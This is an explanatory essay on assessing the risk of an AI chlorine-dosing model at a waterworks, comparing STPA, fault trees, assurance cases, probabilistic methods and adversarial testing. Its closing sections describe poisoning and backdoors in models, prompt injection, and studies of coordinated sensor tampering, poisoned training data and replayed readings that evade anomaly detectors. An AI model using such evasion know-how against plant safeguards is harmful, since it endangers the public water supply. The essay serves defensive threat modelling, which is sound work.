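Researchers have begun to recommend STPA for AI in industrial safety. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes STPA as a complement to traditional methods that captures the interactions between AI, people and procedures. But ordinary STPA represents the AI model as a single box, so the team can say that a dose would be unsafe but has little guidance on what in the model's training would produce it.

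*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Most concerned cars, ships, drones or robots, and none of the listed systems was a power or water plant. Only two of the papers analysed how developers built the system as well as how it ran. Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because a model's error may come from its data or training, and someone who watches only the finished system would not find that cause.

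The DeepSTPA extension adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model, and it divides the model into its internal layers. Researchers tried it on an automatic braking system that learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. The possible unsafe actions they found included a developer leaving secondary goals out of the reward, and poor settings in one layer discarding too much of the information the system needs.

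For the dosing model, the analysis of development is the more useful part. It treats the vendor's data team as a controller, and one of the team's unsafe actions is to supply training records with hardly any cold, cloudy hours. The works can then ask for evidence that the records include enough of these hours, and can agree to send its winter laboratory results back to the vendor. The analysis of layers seems less promising, because an operator normally can't see the layers and a competent developer would already apply several of the remedies that Qi and colleagues list, such as adding varied training data.

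Qi and colleagues concluded that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and STPA only "partially". This was their own judgement, based on comparing their analysis with an earlier one by other researchers. They also rated DeepSTPA high for time, cost and difficulty, and STPA low for all three.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments instead of a detailed diagram of the controller. The researchers divide a task into phases and disturb the system in each phase to find out when it becomes unsafe. They tested a simulated delivery drone with sensor noise, delayed responses and wind of up to 40 miles per hour, then used the results to set operating limits and change the training. Engineers at the waterworks could similarly lower the ammonia readings in old records by 10%, 20% and 50% and see how far the dose falls. The researchers say their method cannot provide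 formal guarantees, and a result from a simulated drone is weak evidence about a chemical process.

### Putting unsafe commands into fault trees

STPA identifies many unsafe commands but does not show which combinations would get past the plant's safeguards. Fault trees show these combinations, but traditional ones leave out most digital errors. Sandia and EPRI combined the two methods for nuclear plants in HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems).

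Engineers first carry out STPA through the step that identifies unsafe commands. They then build an ordinary fault tree, or take an existing one, and insert each unsafe command where it would have the same effect as a broken part. After solving the enlarged tree, they sort its cut sets into those containing only hardware failures, only unsafe digital commands, or both.

A small fault tree for the waterworks shows what this adds. Suppose under-chlorinated water reaches customers only if too little chlorine goes in and staff get no warning. Too little goes in if the pump stops or the chlorine tank runs empty. Staff get no warning if the analyser breaks or the alarm cable fails. That makes 2 × 2 = 4 cut sets. The engineers then add one unsafe digital command to each side: the model sets too low a dose, and the control-room software suppresses the alarm. The tree now has 3 × 3 = 9 cut sets, of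 which four contain only hardware failures, four are mixed and one is purely digital. The original tree did not include the purely digital one, in which nothing has broken.

Williams and Clark found the same effect on a larger scale when they analysed a hypothetical system for supplying water to a nuclear plant's steam generators. The traditional tree had 36 cut sets and the enlarged one had 256, including 100 consisting only of unsafe digital commands. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so a plant with limited money for security could concentrate on the other ten, at least for that hazard.

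The second example in Williams and Clark's *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* is closer to the waterworks. They analysed a laboratory water loop in which a pump and a valve control the level in a tank, and the number of basic events in the fault tree rose from 7 to 30. In the traditional tree, draining the tank took two events, but the enlarged tree showed that one compromised component, either the staff's control screen or a network switch, could produce all the commands needed. They also report that US nuclear plants piloted HAZCADS in 2019 and identified digital hazards behind a real shutdown scenario.

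Neither example contained AI. HAZCADS also omits the last step of STPA, in which the team looks for causes, because engineers can solve the fault tree without it. That is reasonable for deciding which components to protect, but for a learned model it skips the hardest part, which is working out when the model would fail. The tree includes "the model sets too low a dose" without explaining when that would happen.

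### Assurance cases

Even an excellent list of requirements does not show that the finished plant meets them. To show this, safety engineers write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. They divide the main claim into smaller claims and attach test results or other evidence to each. An assurance case for the dosing model would have to address the model's use on its particular river, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate need not do.

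Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adapted the idea to machine learning. Their process has six stages, and each ends with a written argument. For the dosing model, the stages might go as follows:

1. **Scope.** The engineers decide how much of the plant's safety depends on the model. If the fixed logic and the analyser are reliable and independent of it, they can ask less of the model.
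2. **Requirements.** They turn "keep the water safe" into something they can test. For example, in water that is below 5°C and above a set turbidity, the dose must be within 10% of the correct one in at least 995 of 1,000 cases.
3. **Data.** The vendor demonstrates that its records contain enough hours of cold, cloudy water.
4. **Learning.** The vendor justifies its choice of model and reports how it performed during development.
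5. **Verification.** Testers check the model against the requirements, using records that played no part in training.
6. **Deployment.** The works tests the model with its own sensors and controls, including late readings and wrong units.

If a test fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage. It might collect more winter data or find that the requirement itself was wrong.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. A team that starts with poor requirements can produce a convincing case for a model that does the wrong thing. AMLAS therefore pairs well with STPA, which would supply the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that finish learning before they go into service, as the dosing model does. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the process to systems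 that learn by trial and error.

The process produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence. The waterworks would have to revisit much of its own evidence after every quarterly update. The vendor would write most of the safety case and has an incentive to look for evidence that its product is safe, so the waterworks, or a reviewer it trusts, should look for counterexamples.

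### Cost, skill and the missing ranking

The most practical objection to STPA is the amount of work it takes. Berger (2024) warns in *STPA Guide* that even a narrow system can lead to an extensive analysis. She wrote the guide at the Finnish research centre VTT as an alternative to the nearly 200-page handbook. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning in industry. They found that STPA and FMEA could give that work a useful structure but would be hard to fit with the industry's fast pace.

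Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA has taken much less time and money than the older methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) offers some support, describing a pilot study of service reliability at Google on which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The pilot study concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if done at the start. That is a good result for Google, though it is a judgement made with hindsight about ordinary software. A mid-sized waterworks may not have two engineers to spare for five months. It would be sensible for the vendor to analyse the dosing system once for all forty of its customers, and for each waterworks to add its own river, staff and alarms to the analysis.

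The quality of the result also depends on who does the analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested this with 59 of its staff in a series of seminars and workshops. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports that they learned the method and found real design flaws that earlier reviewers had missed. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, so he was assessing his own method. Teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results, and participants considered it important to have an expert on hand.

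NRC staff were more worried about judging other people's work. They had no guidance for reviewing a safety case that relied heavily on STPA, and no criteria for deciding whether the people who wrote it were competent. A waterworks manager who hires a consultant would have the same problem, with far less expertise to draw on.

Advocates have tried to make the method less dependent on talent. Berger calls the handbook vague on how to find the causes of unsafe commands and offers more detailed steps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure to help beginners who get stuck and to expose gaps in the list of scenarios. FMEA and HAZOP depend on the team too, since much of the work in both consists of knowledgeable people thinking of what could go wrong.

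The objection that STPA does not rank its results by likelihood is harder to answer. STPA is deliberately a worst-case method, so the team records an unsafe command even if it would be rare or a safeguard already exists. A manager who can afford only one of a second analyser and an outside review of the model may therefore have dozens of requirements and no indication of which to pay for first.

Leveson and Thomas would say that ranking by probability gives false precision, because software and people do not fail at random. Berger, however, suggests ranking the results with risk priority numbers, as in FMEA. This gives the manager an order of priority but brings back the guesses about likelihood that STPA was meant to avoid. The NRC staff saw STPA and probability calculations as complementary, with STPA better at finding design flaws.

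Without probabilities, the works could still deal first with any single event that leads to serious harm, then with pairs of events that share a cause, such as one faulty update that affects both the model and the alarm software. But its staff would not know whether a given pair is likely to occur once in ten years or once in ten thousand, and that may determine whether a second analyser is worth buying.

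## The case for calculating the probability of failure

The manager of the waterworks still has to choose between a second chlorine analyser and an outside review of the dosing model. Because money is limited, somebody will rank the risks. Supporters of calculation argue that without likelihoods, the ranking may depend on who argues most forcefully. According to The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, an industry standard for analysing information risk, executives cannot set priorities effectively if they know only that a loss is possible.

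Nuclear risk analysts have calculated the probability of failure since the 1970s. Reliability engineers also favor this approach, as do security specialists who want to express cyber risk in money. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) gives an example from the space shuttle. Engineers had used FMEA on the shuttle's auxiliary power units and found 313 scenarios, 106 of which they put on a list of critical items. In a later calculation, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those were not on the critical list. Twenty scenarios are easier to manage than 106, though Apostolakis, an MIT professor, was defending his own field.

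### Event trees and fault trees

The nuclear industry uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). As the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains, analysts choose an outcome to prevent, such as damage to the reactor core, and list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken pipe. They estimate how often each event happens, then draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard either works or fails. To get the frequency of one path through the tree, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch on the path. They then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in the same harm.

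Suppose the dosing model proposes an unsafely low dose twice a year. The fixed logic fails to stop such a dose once in 100 times, and staff miss the analyser's alarm once in 10. With these invented numbers, the event tree has three paths:

| Fixed logic | Alarm | Result | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the dose (99%) | Not needed | No harm | 1.98 |
| Lets it through (1%) | Staff respond (90%) | Staff correct the dose in time | 0.018 |
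| Lets it through (1%) | Staff miss it (10%) | Under-chlorinated water reaches customers | 0.002 |

The expected frequency of harm is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years on average.

Analysts use fault trees to work out the branch probabilities. The 10% chance that the alarm fails might consist of a 4% chance that the analyser reads high, a 1% chance that the alarm software fails and a 5% chance that staff overlook a working alarm. Any one of these faults is enough to defeat the alarm, so analysts add the probabilities, which slightly overstates the total because two faults can happen at once. Where a failure requires several faults to happen together, analysts multiply their probabilities.

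The manager can now compare the two purchases. A second, independent analyser would nearly eliminate the 4% but not change the other 6%, so the frequency of harm would fall to about 0.0012 a year. If the outside review halved the number of unsafe doses, the frequency would fall to 0.001. The inputs are too rough for this difference to matter, so the manager could reasonably choose the cheaper option.

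The calculation also works in reverse, from a tolerable rate of harm to a requirement for the AI. In the railway example in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), analysts estimate how many people will be on the tracks over a given number of operating hours, then use the safety requirements to work out what percentage of them an AI system must detect. If the waterworks will tolerate harm once in 1,000 years and trusts its figures for the logic and the alarm, it can require the vendor to keep unsafe proposals to one a year.

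### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose the alarm software requires a higher chlorine level when the ammonia reading is high, because chlorine that has reacted with ammonia disinfects less well. If a film grows over the ammonia probe, the low reading reduces both the dose and the chlorine level at which the alarm sounds. Staff will then miss the alarm every time. If all the unsafe doses arise in this way, the frequency of harm is 2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years. That is ten times the earlier figure, although the model makes no more mistakes than before.

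This common-cause failure also changes which safeguard is worth paying for:

| Measure | Harm per year if failures are independent | Harm per year if the probe misleads both model and alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Second analyser, same alarm software | 0.0012 | 0.02 |
| Review that halves unsafe doses | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Alarm limit that ignores the ammonia probe | 0.002 | 0.002 |

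The best measure in the right-hand column is changing the alarm settings, which may cost almost nothing. The second analyser is useless there because its readings would go to the same software, which would still misinterpret them.

Even 0.02 may be an underestimate, because a fouled probe will often produce doses that are too low but still within the permitted range. If the logic let through half of the unsafe doses instead of one in 100, the expected rate of harm could rise to once a year.

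Nuclear engineers have worried about shared faults for decades, and digital equipment has made the problem harder. *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (Chen, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) describes a Korean reactor design in which one failure could affect all 16 identical processors in one part of the protection system. *Demonstration of Integrated Hazard Analysis for Digital Reactor Trip Systems* (Shorthill, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports 13 single events that could each disable the protection system it modelled. At least 12 were common-cause failures, eight of them in software.

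Redundancy can still be worth having. In *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculated the effect of replacing a plant's older shutdown system with a digital one in four separate divisions. The probability that the system would fail when needed fell from 4.3 to 1.3 in a million. About 95% of the remaining probability came from one event, a common-cause failure of the control rods, so a fifth division of electronics would lower it very little. None of these reactor systems contained machine learning.

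### Forty waterworks with one model

A waterworks that calculates only its own risk will miss the risk that all forty of the vendor's customers fail together. If the forty fail independently, each 0.002 times a year, one of them will send out unsafe water every 12 or 13 years on average. If every failure instead comes from a faulty update that reaches all of them, all forty will fail at once, on average once every 500 years, affecting 8 million people if each works is the same size. The expected number of failures is 0.08 a year in both cases, and each works would calculate the same 0.002, so only the vendor or a regulator is in a position to see the difference.

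Buying from different vendors helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five gave less than half the expected gain in reliability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models' errors are correlated, more so among larger models and among models from the same company.

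*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that how much correlation researchers find depends on how much they would expect between independent models. For example, two models that both fail the hardest problem in a test may not share a flaw. These studies also looked at language models, and two dosing models trained on different rivers might well differ more. A water treatment works should still ask for evidence that they do before using one to check the other.

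### Bayesian networks

In practice, a fouled probe would probably cause some, but not all, of the unsafe doses. A Bayesian network can represent this in a diagram where each node is an uncertain event and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the state of its causes. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes networks for physical plant that link software vulnerabilities to critical components and then to hazards.

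The waterworks needs only three nodes: the probe, the dose and the alarm. Arrows run from the probe to each of the other two. The inputs, again invented, are as follows:

- The probe is fouled in 4% of weeks.
- The model proposes an unsafe dose in 50% of weeks when the probe is fouled and in 2% of weeks when it is clean.
- Staff miss the alarm every time when the probe is fouled and 10% of the time when it is clean.

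The probability of an unsafe dose in a given week is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0392, which comes to about two a year, as before. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the probe is fouled, given an unsafe dose:

P(fouled | unsafe dose) = (0.5 × 0.04) / 0.0392 ≈ 0.51

Staff will therefore miss the alarm for about 56% of unsafe doses (0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.1), and the frequency of harm is about 0.011 a year, between the two earlier figures. Staff can also use the network during an incident. When they discover an unsafe dose, the chance that the probe is fouled rises from 4% to 51%, so they should check the probe first.

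The main drawback is the number of inputs. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, unless the engineers simplify the table. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also notes that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts, though it covers catastrophic risks from advanced AI rather than infrastructure.

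### FAIR and losses in money

Security teams more often use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which defines risk as the probable frequency and probable size of future losses. The analyst first describes one loss scenario, such as "an intruder corrupts a model update and the plant has to shut down". The loss frequency is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds. The size of the loss includes direct costs, such as repairs, and the costs that follow when customers, courts or regulators react.

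Analysts enter ranges rather than single numbers because their data are never perfect. They typically use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The waterworks might estimate 0.5 to 2 attempts a year, a 2% to 10% chance of success and a loss of $0.5 million to $4 million. One draw might be 1 attempt, 5% and $2 million, which gives an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If every value in each range is equally likely, the average over many draws will be about $170,000, with extremes of $5,000 and $800,000. *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (Linford, 2020) explains that the analyst can report the whole distribution or a single figure, such as the average, depending on what the decision-maker wants.

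A result in dollars lets the manager compare a cyber risk with the cost of a new pump, as NIST's portfolio guidance recommends. But FAIR measures loss to the organisation that owns the asset. It counts customers' illness only to the extent that it costs the works money, for example in compensation or fines. A public utility that relied on FAIR alone could therefore undervalue the harm it most needs to prevent.

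FAIR also handles common causes of failure poorly. The standard assumes that its factors are independent, and Jackson and colleagues criticise some FAIR-style models for missing the dependencies that a Bayesian network can represent. An analyst who assessed the model and the alarm in separate scenarios could easily overlook the probe they share.

### Reliability engineering for a model that changes

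All these methods need failure rates. Reliability engineers calculate a rate by dividing the number of failures by exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. They also record repairs, to see whether the rate improves afterwards. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that these ideas still work for AI if engineers redefine the terms. For the dosing model, the definitions might look like this:

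| Term | Pump | Driverless car | Dosing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The pump stops | The car leaves autonomous mode | A laboratory sample shows that the proposed dose was unsafe |
| Exposure | Hours of running | Miles driven | Doses proposed, with a separate count for cold, cloudy water |
| Repair | A new bearing | A software update | A quarterly retraining |

The choice of which events to count as failures matters a great deal. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes one study of driverless cars that counted every exit from autonomous mode and another that counted errors in the perception system. Exits are easy to record, but counting only exits misses dangerous driving when nobody takes over.

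Pan and colleagues show why exposure, in this case miles driven, matters, using data from tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo drove so much further that its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, against 0.593 for Zoox. Comparing the raw counts would have ranked the two companies in the wrong order. Collections of AI incidents from news reports have the same problem, since they rarely record how much people used the system.

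To measure improvement, Pan and colleagues assumed that the expected number of events in month *t* was miles driven × e^(a + bt), where *a* sets the starting rate and *b* its trend. A negative *b* means the cars are becoming more reliable per mile. The number of events per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI. Waymo's fell by about 2%, but it varied so much from month to month that the researchers could not distinguish this from no change.

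The waterworks would find it even harder to tell whether retraining the model had worked. Two unsafe doses a year is an average of half a dose per quarter. If unsafe doses occur at random, the chance of a quarter with none is e^(−0.5), or 61%, even if the retraining changed nothing. By the time there is enough data to show a change, the vendor will have replaced the model again. Pan and colleagues therefore say that evidence is no longer valid once the model changes, and that engineers should retest whatever the change affects.

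Engineers can sometimes still use the old records. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a method for autonomous vehicles that move to new operating conditions. The method gives the earlier failure-free operation a reduced weight, combines it with the new records and calculates a cautious bound on reliability. A works that took over a model from another river could do something similar, though its engineers would have to justify the weight they chose.

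Estimates of exposure also have to account for operating conditions. If the model makes all its errors in cold, cloudy water, a harsh winter that doubles the share of such water will double the overall error rate, even though the model hasn't changed. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that would suit this problem well, because it keeps a separate estimate for each situation and updates it with data from operation.

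### What rough numbers are good for

The obvious objection is that many of these inputs are guesses. Apostolakis himself accepted in 2003 that PRA did not handle software failures well, and he praised analysts for not rushing to assign failure rates to software on dubious assumptions. The figure of two unsafe doses a year also rests on dubious assumptions unless the works has records to support it.

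Defenders reply that managers rely on guesses anyway and that numbers make those guesses explicit. An engineer who writes "the alarm is a reliable backup" has assumed that it is independent of the model, perhaps without realising it. To put the chance of a missed alarm at one in 10, the engineer has to state what could cause one and whether the same thing could cause the model to err. Experts had assumed that severe core damage was extremely unlikely until the first large nuclear PRA, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimated one event per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, a much higher frequency than they had expected. The study also identified a route, missed in traditional analysis, by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building.

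Failure probabilities can also be stated as rough estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as factors of ten, for general-purpose AI systems with little failure history, and requires assessors to document their assumptions. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* calls an estimate "usefully precise" when more precision would not change the decision. By that definition, a rough estimate is precise enough for choosing the alarm settings at the waterworks. If the fouled probe causes all the unsafe doses, separating the alarm from the probe cuts the harm tenfold whether the model errs twice a year or twenty times, because the error rate cancels out of the comparison.

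Comparisons like this are the best argument for calculation. The total is much less trustworthy. If a manager told the public to expect harm only once in 500 years, he or she would be claiming far more than the inputs can support. Apostolakis agrees that people should never decide a safety question on numbers alone, and he wants independent experts to review every assessment before anyone acts on it.

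Calculating the probability of failure is least convincing when someone wants the system to fail. The figure of one in 100 for the fixed logic applies to accidental dosing errors. An intruder who has learned the permitted range can choose a harmful dose just inside it, and the logic will let that dose through every time.

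## The case for testing the system by attacking it

Security testers would start with that intruder. An accidental fault causes harm only if it happens to meet a weakness in the plant, whereas an attacker looks for the weakness first. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues warn in *Threat Modeling*, an article on Microsoft's practice, that developers may dismiss a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random, although an attacker can deliberately create the conditions that trigger it. At 288 doses a day, the dosing model would run into such a flaw by chance about once in 9,500 years, but an attacker who knew the conditions would not have to wait for chance.

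Testers also distrust assessments by a system's builders, who tend to test it against their own assumptions. If, according to the risk file, only the vendor can install an update, a tester tries to install one. Paper analysis still helps testers decide what to attack, and many begin with a threat model, a methodical review of how someone could abuse a design.

### Threat modelling with STRIDE

Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, dates the company's documented methods to 1999. Its best-known method, STRIDE, takes its name from six types of threat:

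- **Spoofing:** could someone pose as the vendor or a member of staff?
- **Tampering:** could someone change data or software without permission?
- **Repudiation:** could someone do something and plausibly deny it?
- **Information disclosure:** could someone read what they shouldn't?
- **Denial of service:** could someone make the system unavailable?
- **Elevation of privilege:** could someone gain powers they shouldn't have?

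The team first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and marks the trust boundaries, such as the one between the vendor's network and the plant. Hernan and colleagues suggest ways to check the diagram. For example, if it shows data going into a database but nobody reading it, the team has probably left someone out.

The team then asks the questions of each element, though not all six apply to every kind. A simple diagram of the waterworks would produce 49 questions:

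| Kind of element | At the waterworks | Threats that apply | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside people and devices | Vendor, control-room staff, river sensors, analyser, pump | Spoofing, repudiation | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Processes | Dosing model, fixed logic | All six | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Data stores | Plant records | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Data flows | Eight, including sensor readings, vendor updates and dose settings | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | 8 × 3 = 24 |

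Many of the 49 will not matter, so the team has to rate them. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and says that many or most are not meaningful. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises teams to record who could carry out each threat, what that person would need first, what they would do and what harm would follow. The team then rates the severity and creates tasks to treat the threat and test the treatment. A partial safeguard can be worthwhile if it slows an attacker or limits the damage.

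STRIDE mainly helps people remember types of threat they might otherwise miss. Microsoft warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker, which can reveal design flaws that the six questions miss. Teams can apply the questions to interactions instead of elements. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) found no significant difference in precision between the two approaches among 45 students. Either way, finding no threats in any individual part does not prove that the whole system is secure. Hernan and colleagues accept that threats often appear only when engineers join systems together, and Leveson objects to studying parts separately for much the same reason.

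### Attacks specific to AI

A team could apply STRIDE to the dosing model without considering its training data. One public reference that helps to fill this gap is ATLAS, a catalogue of the goals and techniques of people who attack AI systems. It is maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary intrusions, and includes case studies from real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. Testers can take a technique from ATLAS and ask whether it would work at their own plant. However, Thapa and colleagues list ATLAS among the tools at an early stage.

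NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, revised in 2025, is more useful for describing a test precisely. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, what the attacker can alter, how much the attacker knows about the model, and the stage of the model's life when the attack occurs. A tester who reports that the dosing model "resisted attack" should therefore say whether the simulated attacker had a copy of the model or could only observe its doses.

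Four broad classes of attack matter most for infrastructure:

- **Attacks on training data**, or poisoning, make the model learn something false. Some create a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only under particular conditions. Thapa and colleagues note that such a model can pass ordinary validation if the test data do not include those conditions.
- **Attacks on inputs** leave the model alone and alter the readings it receives in service.
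- **Attacks on the supply chain** compromise a model, a software library or an update before it reaches the operator.
- **Instructions hidden in text**, or prompt injection, affect language models. *AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, where the instructions arrive in something like a web page or email.

The fourth class doesn't apply to the dosing model, because that model takes only numbers as input, but it would apply to a language model that summarised the works' maintenance records.

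### A threat model for the waterworks

The engineers might keep six of the threats for testing. They could build a copy of the system from the same software, spare controllers and old plant records, with no connection to the real pumps.

| Threat | Type | Possible harm | What a test on the copy could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder lowers the ammonia reading | Tampering | Too little chlorine | How far the dose falls, and whether the fixed logic or the alarm responds |
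| An intruder sends old analyser readings to the control room | Tampering | Staff do not know that the water is unsafe | Whether the software detects repeated data |
| Someone adds false records to the training data | Tampering | The next version doses badly | Whether the vendor's checks catch the records, and what a model trained on them does |
| An attacker poses as the vendor and sends an update | Spoofing | The attacker controls the doses | Whether the copy rejects the update |
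| An employee widens the permitted range of doses and denies it | Repudiation | The fixed logic lets unsafe doses through | Whether the logs show who made the change |
| An attacker overloads the network | Denial of service | Staff cannot switch the model off from the control room | Whether the fallback starts without them |

The engineers should probably test the false ammonia reading first, because it could mislead the alarm software as well as the model. The test also takes little work, since they only need to alter old readings and run them through the copy.

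Attacking a copy of the system would show less about people and old equipment. The manager could not learn from it whether the night shift would believe the alarm, or whether a controller that has run for 15 years would behave like the spare one. A practice drill could help show how the night shift would respond.

### Results from industrial data

Three studies from 2026 used similar methods. They altered recorded data from industrial equipment and tested whether anomaly detectors, which look for unusual readings, still worked. Their results are more relevant to the waterworks' alarm than to its dosing model, because none of the detectors controlled a plant.

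In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks using data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. One model assessed the condition of parts such as the pump, and a detector checked the sensors for tampering. The attacker knew both models and controlled up to four channels. The detector caught 82.8% of random changes to single channels, but in 64.7% of the combinations of channels and assessments examined, a small coordinated change could shift the assessment with almost no effect on the detector.

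The testers then looked for attacks that would make a worn part seem healthier without raising an alarm, and found them in 94 of 680 cases. An auditor who could check only ten cases would find a median of four failures by checking the most suspicious first, and none by checking in random order. This is good evidence for the testers' main claim that random faults made the detector look much safer than it was against an attacker who knew its weaknesses.

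*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested detectors whose training data an attacker could tamper with. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on records from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, that were supposed to show normal operation. The attacker could add records of attacks to this data but could not change the data used to set the alarm threshold or run the final test. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks with few false alarms.

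Adding one false record for every hundred genuine ones cut the score of the best detector, a neural network, from 0.881 to 0.440. The second-best fell from 0.876 to 0.398. Principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical method, started at 0.813 and never lost more than 0.045, even with ten false records per hundred. An operator who chose a detector by its score on clean data would therefore have picked the neural network, which scored far lower than principal component analysis under attack. The attacker didn't tailor the false records to any particular detector, so a more skilled attacker might do more damage.

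In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) asked whether results from a simulator hold for real equipment. He applied the same types of disturbance, derived from an STPA of a real liquid-sodium test loop, to data from that loop and from a simulated chemical plant. In the main comparison, the attacker understood the physics of the process and stayed within permitted limits, but did not adapt to the detectors. Blakely allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that checks every 30 seconds.

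| Disturbance | Simulator: best classical detector | Simulator: best neural detector | Real loop: best classical detector | Real loop: best neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of altered readings flagged, not shares of attacks detected at any point. Classical statistical detectors still did well on the real loop, where the best of them flagged every altered reading, to the nearest percent, for seven of nine disturbances, but the neural detectors did badly. Blakely thinks they might do better in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes its product, because his loop ran almost entirely in a steady state. The zeros for replayed readings matter most to the waterworks because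 they suggest that it should not rely on an anomaly detector to protect the analyser's signal.

### How plants differ from laboratories

Tests like these concentrate on one model at a time. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on AI security in infrastructure and concluded that the wider system needs as much attention. They sort the risk into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Question for the waterworks |
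|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New ways to attack or defend with AI | Could someone who knows little about water treatment now plan an attack on the dosing? |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways in through data, models, suppliers and unapproved AI tools | Who can alter the training records or an update? |
| Cross-system propagation | How a failure spreads | Would a corrupted update reach all forty works? |
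| Control authority | Who or what is really in control under pressure | Can staff override the model in time? |
| Response capacity | Whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover from an attack | Can the night shift restore the last good version? |

The review focuses on large general-purpose models and AI agents, so some of it applies only loosely to a small dosing model. The evidence is also uneven, since Thapa and colleagues used 157 sources for the first dimension and only 23 for the spread of failures between systems. They say these counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often incidents happen.

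Their most useful finding for testers is that research and plant conditions differ in all five dimensions. Researchers typically assume they can repeat experiments offline, inspect the model and data, and set clear limits on what the attacker can do. Operators can seldom stop their equipment and can tolerate few false alarms. Their controllers are old, and vendors keep the models closed. A defence that needs full access to the model or frequent retraining may therefore work in a paper but be impossible to install in a plant.

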